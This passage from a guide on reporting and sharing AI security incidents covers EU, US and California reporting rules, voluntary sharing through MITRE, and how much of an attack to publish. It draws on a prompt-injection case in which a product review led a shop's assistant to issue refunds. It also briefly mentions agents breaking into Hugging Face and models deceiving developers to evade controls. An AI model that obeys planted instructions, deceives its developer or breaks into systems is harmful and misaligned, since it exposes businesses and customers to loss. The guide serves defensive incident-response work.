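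The dates of some of these rules could still change. A broader EU proposal on data, privacy and cybersecurity rules was still in a separate legislative process when DLA Piper described it in summer 2026. In the United States, CISA postponed its target for the final CIRCIA rule to May 2026, so organisations in critical sectors should check whether the rule is in force before relying on the table.

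### Attacks that trigger no AI-specific duty

The kettle attack meets none of the AI-specific triggers in the table. The assistant is probably not a high-risk system, £590 is not serious harm to property, and the shop does not develop frontier models, the large and highly capable models that the California and New York laws cover. The MathGPT case would not have met these triggers either.

Even serious attacks can fall outside legal reporting requirements. SB 53 covers the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to its clause on loss of control, so the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would not have met that clause unless someone had been hurt. The clause on deception requires no injury, but it covers only a model that deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed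 to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The EU code is the main exception. It treats the theft of a model's weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer should report within five days whether or not anyone is hurt. The rule covers only the most capable general-purpose models, so it doesn't apply to a shop's fraud detector.

These gaps exist because the AI laws were designed mainly to prevent injury, discrimination and catastrophe, while attackers usually want money, data or a copy of the model. The general cyber rules therefore cover more attacks on machine-learning systems. If the shop were a medium-sized online marketplace in the EU, the theft of its fraud detector could be a significant incident under NIS2, because the EU's detailed rules for such companies include the theft of trade secrets. The kettle refunds would be far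 below the same rules' financial threshold, the lower of €500,000 and 5 per cent of annual turnover.

Data-protection law covers the widest range of incidents. A leak of 40 addresses may require a report even if the shop loses no money. A wrongful refund changes a customer's order record, which a lawyer might count as a breach of personal data. The risk to the customer is probably too small to require notification, but the shop would still have to document the breach.

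Contracts can impose stricter duties than any of these laws. A payment company or an insurer may require the shop to report fraud within a day, so the shop should list those deadlines beside the legal ones.

### Voluntary sharing

Many attacks trigger no legal duty to report, so other organisations will hear about them only if the victims choose to share. MITRE runs an AI incident-sharing scheme alongside ATLAS. An organisation can submit an account of an attack, and MITRE passes protected, anonymised information to the scheme's members. This suits the shop, which wants other retailers to check their assistants but does not want its name in the news. CISA also accepts voluntary reports and can warn other companies or government agencies.

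Anonymising a report takes more than deleting the company's name. If only one shop sells the K200 kettle, naming the kettle identifies the shop. The shop should write "a household appliance" instead and round the loss. It should keep the model's version and the assistant's permissions, because readers need these details to judge whether their own systems are exposed.

A 2015 US law has given companies some protection from liability when they share cyber-threat information. Congress let the law lapse in autumn 2025 and then renewed it for a short period, so companies should check that it is in force before relying on its protection.

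It is harder to decide whether to publish the exact attack. With ordinary software, researchers often wait for a patch before publishing the details. There is no complete patch for a planted instruction, so it may keep working on many companies' assistants, and anyone can copy and use it. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger than for most software flaws. Publishing the wording also helps defenders less than they might hope, because a filter for that wording does not stop a reworded version.

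Sharing incident details also helps defenders, because attackers share techniques among themselves and a defender who has never seen a real example will write poor tests. Secrecy can also let a company put off a repair. Cline did not act on a privately reported weakness for weeks, then acted within half an hour once the researcher published it. The attack on Cline came eight days after publication, but the timing does not show whether publication helped the attacker. A company should still assume that attackers will read anything it or a researcher publishes.

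The shop can share how the attack worked separately from the exact text of the review. It should publish that a product review made an assistant issue refunds, along with the permissions that made this possible and the payment rule that stopped it. Another shop could act on that the same day without seeing the review. The exact text could go to MITRE and the model's supplier, under a sharing limit, for use in their tests. If the text only exploits a model's general tendency to follow instructions, publishing it after the shop has finished its repairs would do little harm. If it reliably defeats a safeguard that many companies share, the shop should keep it restricted until the supplier has had time to respond, and agree a date to review the restriction.
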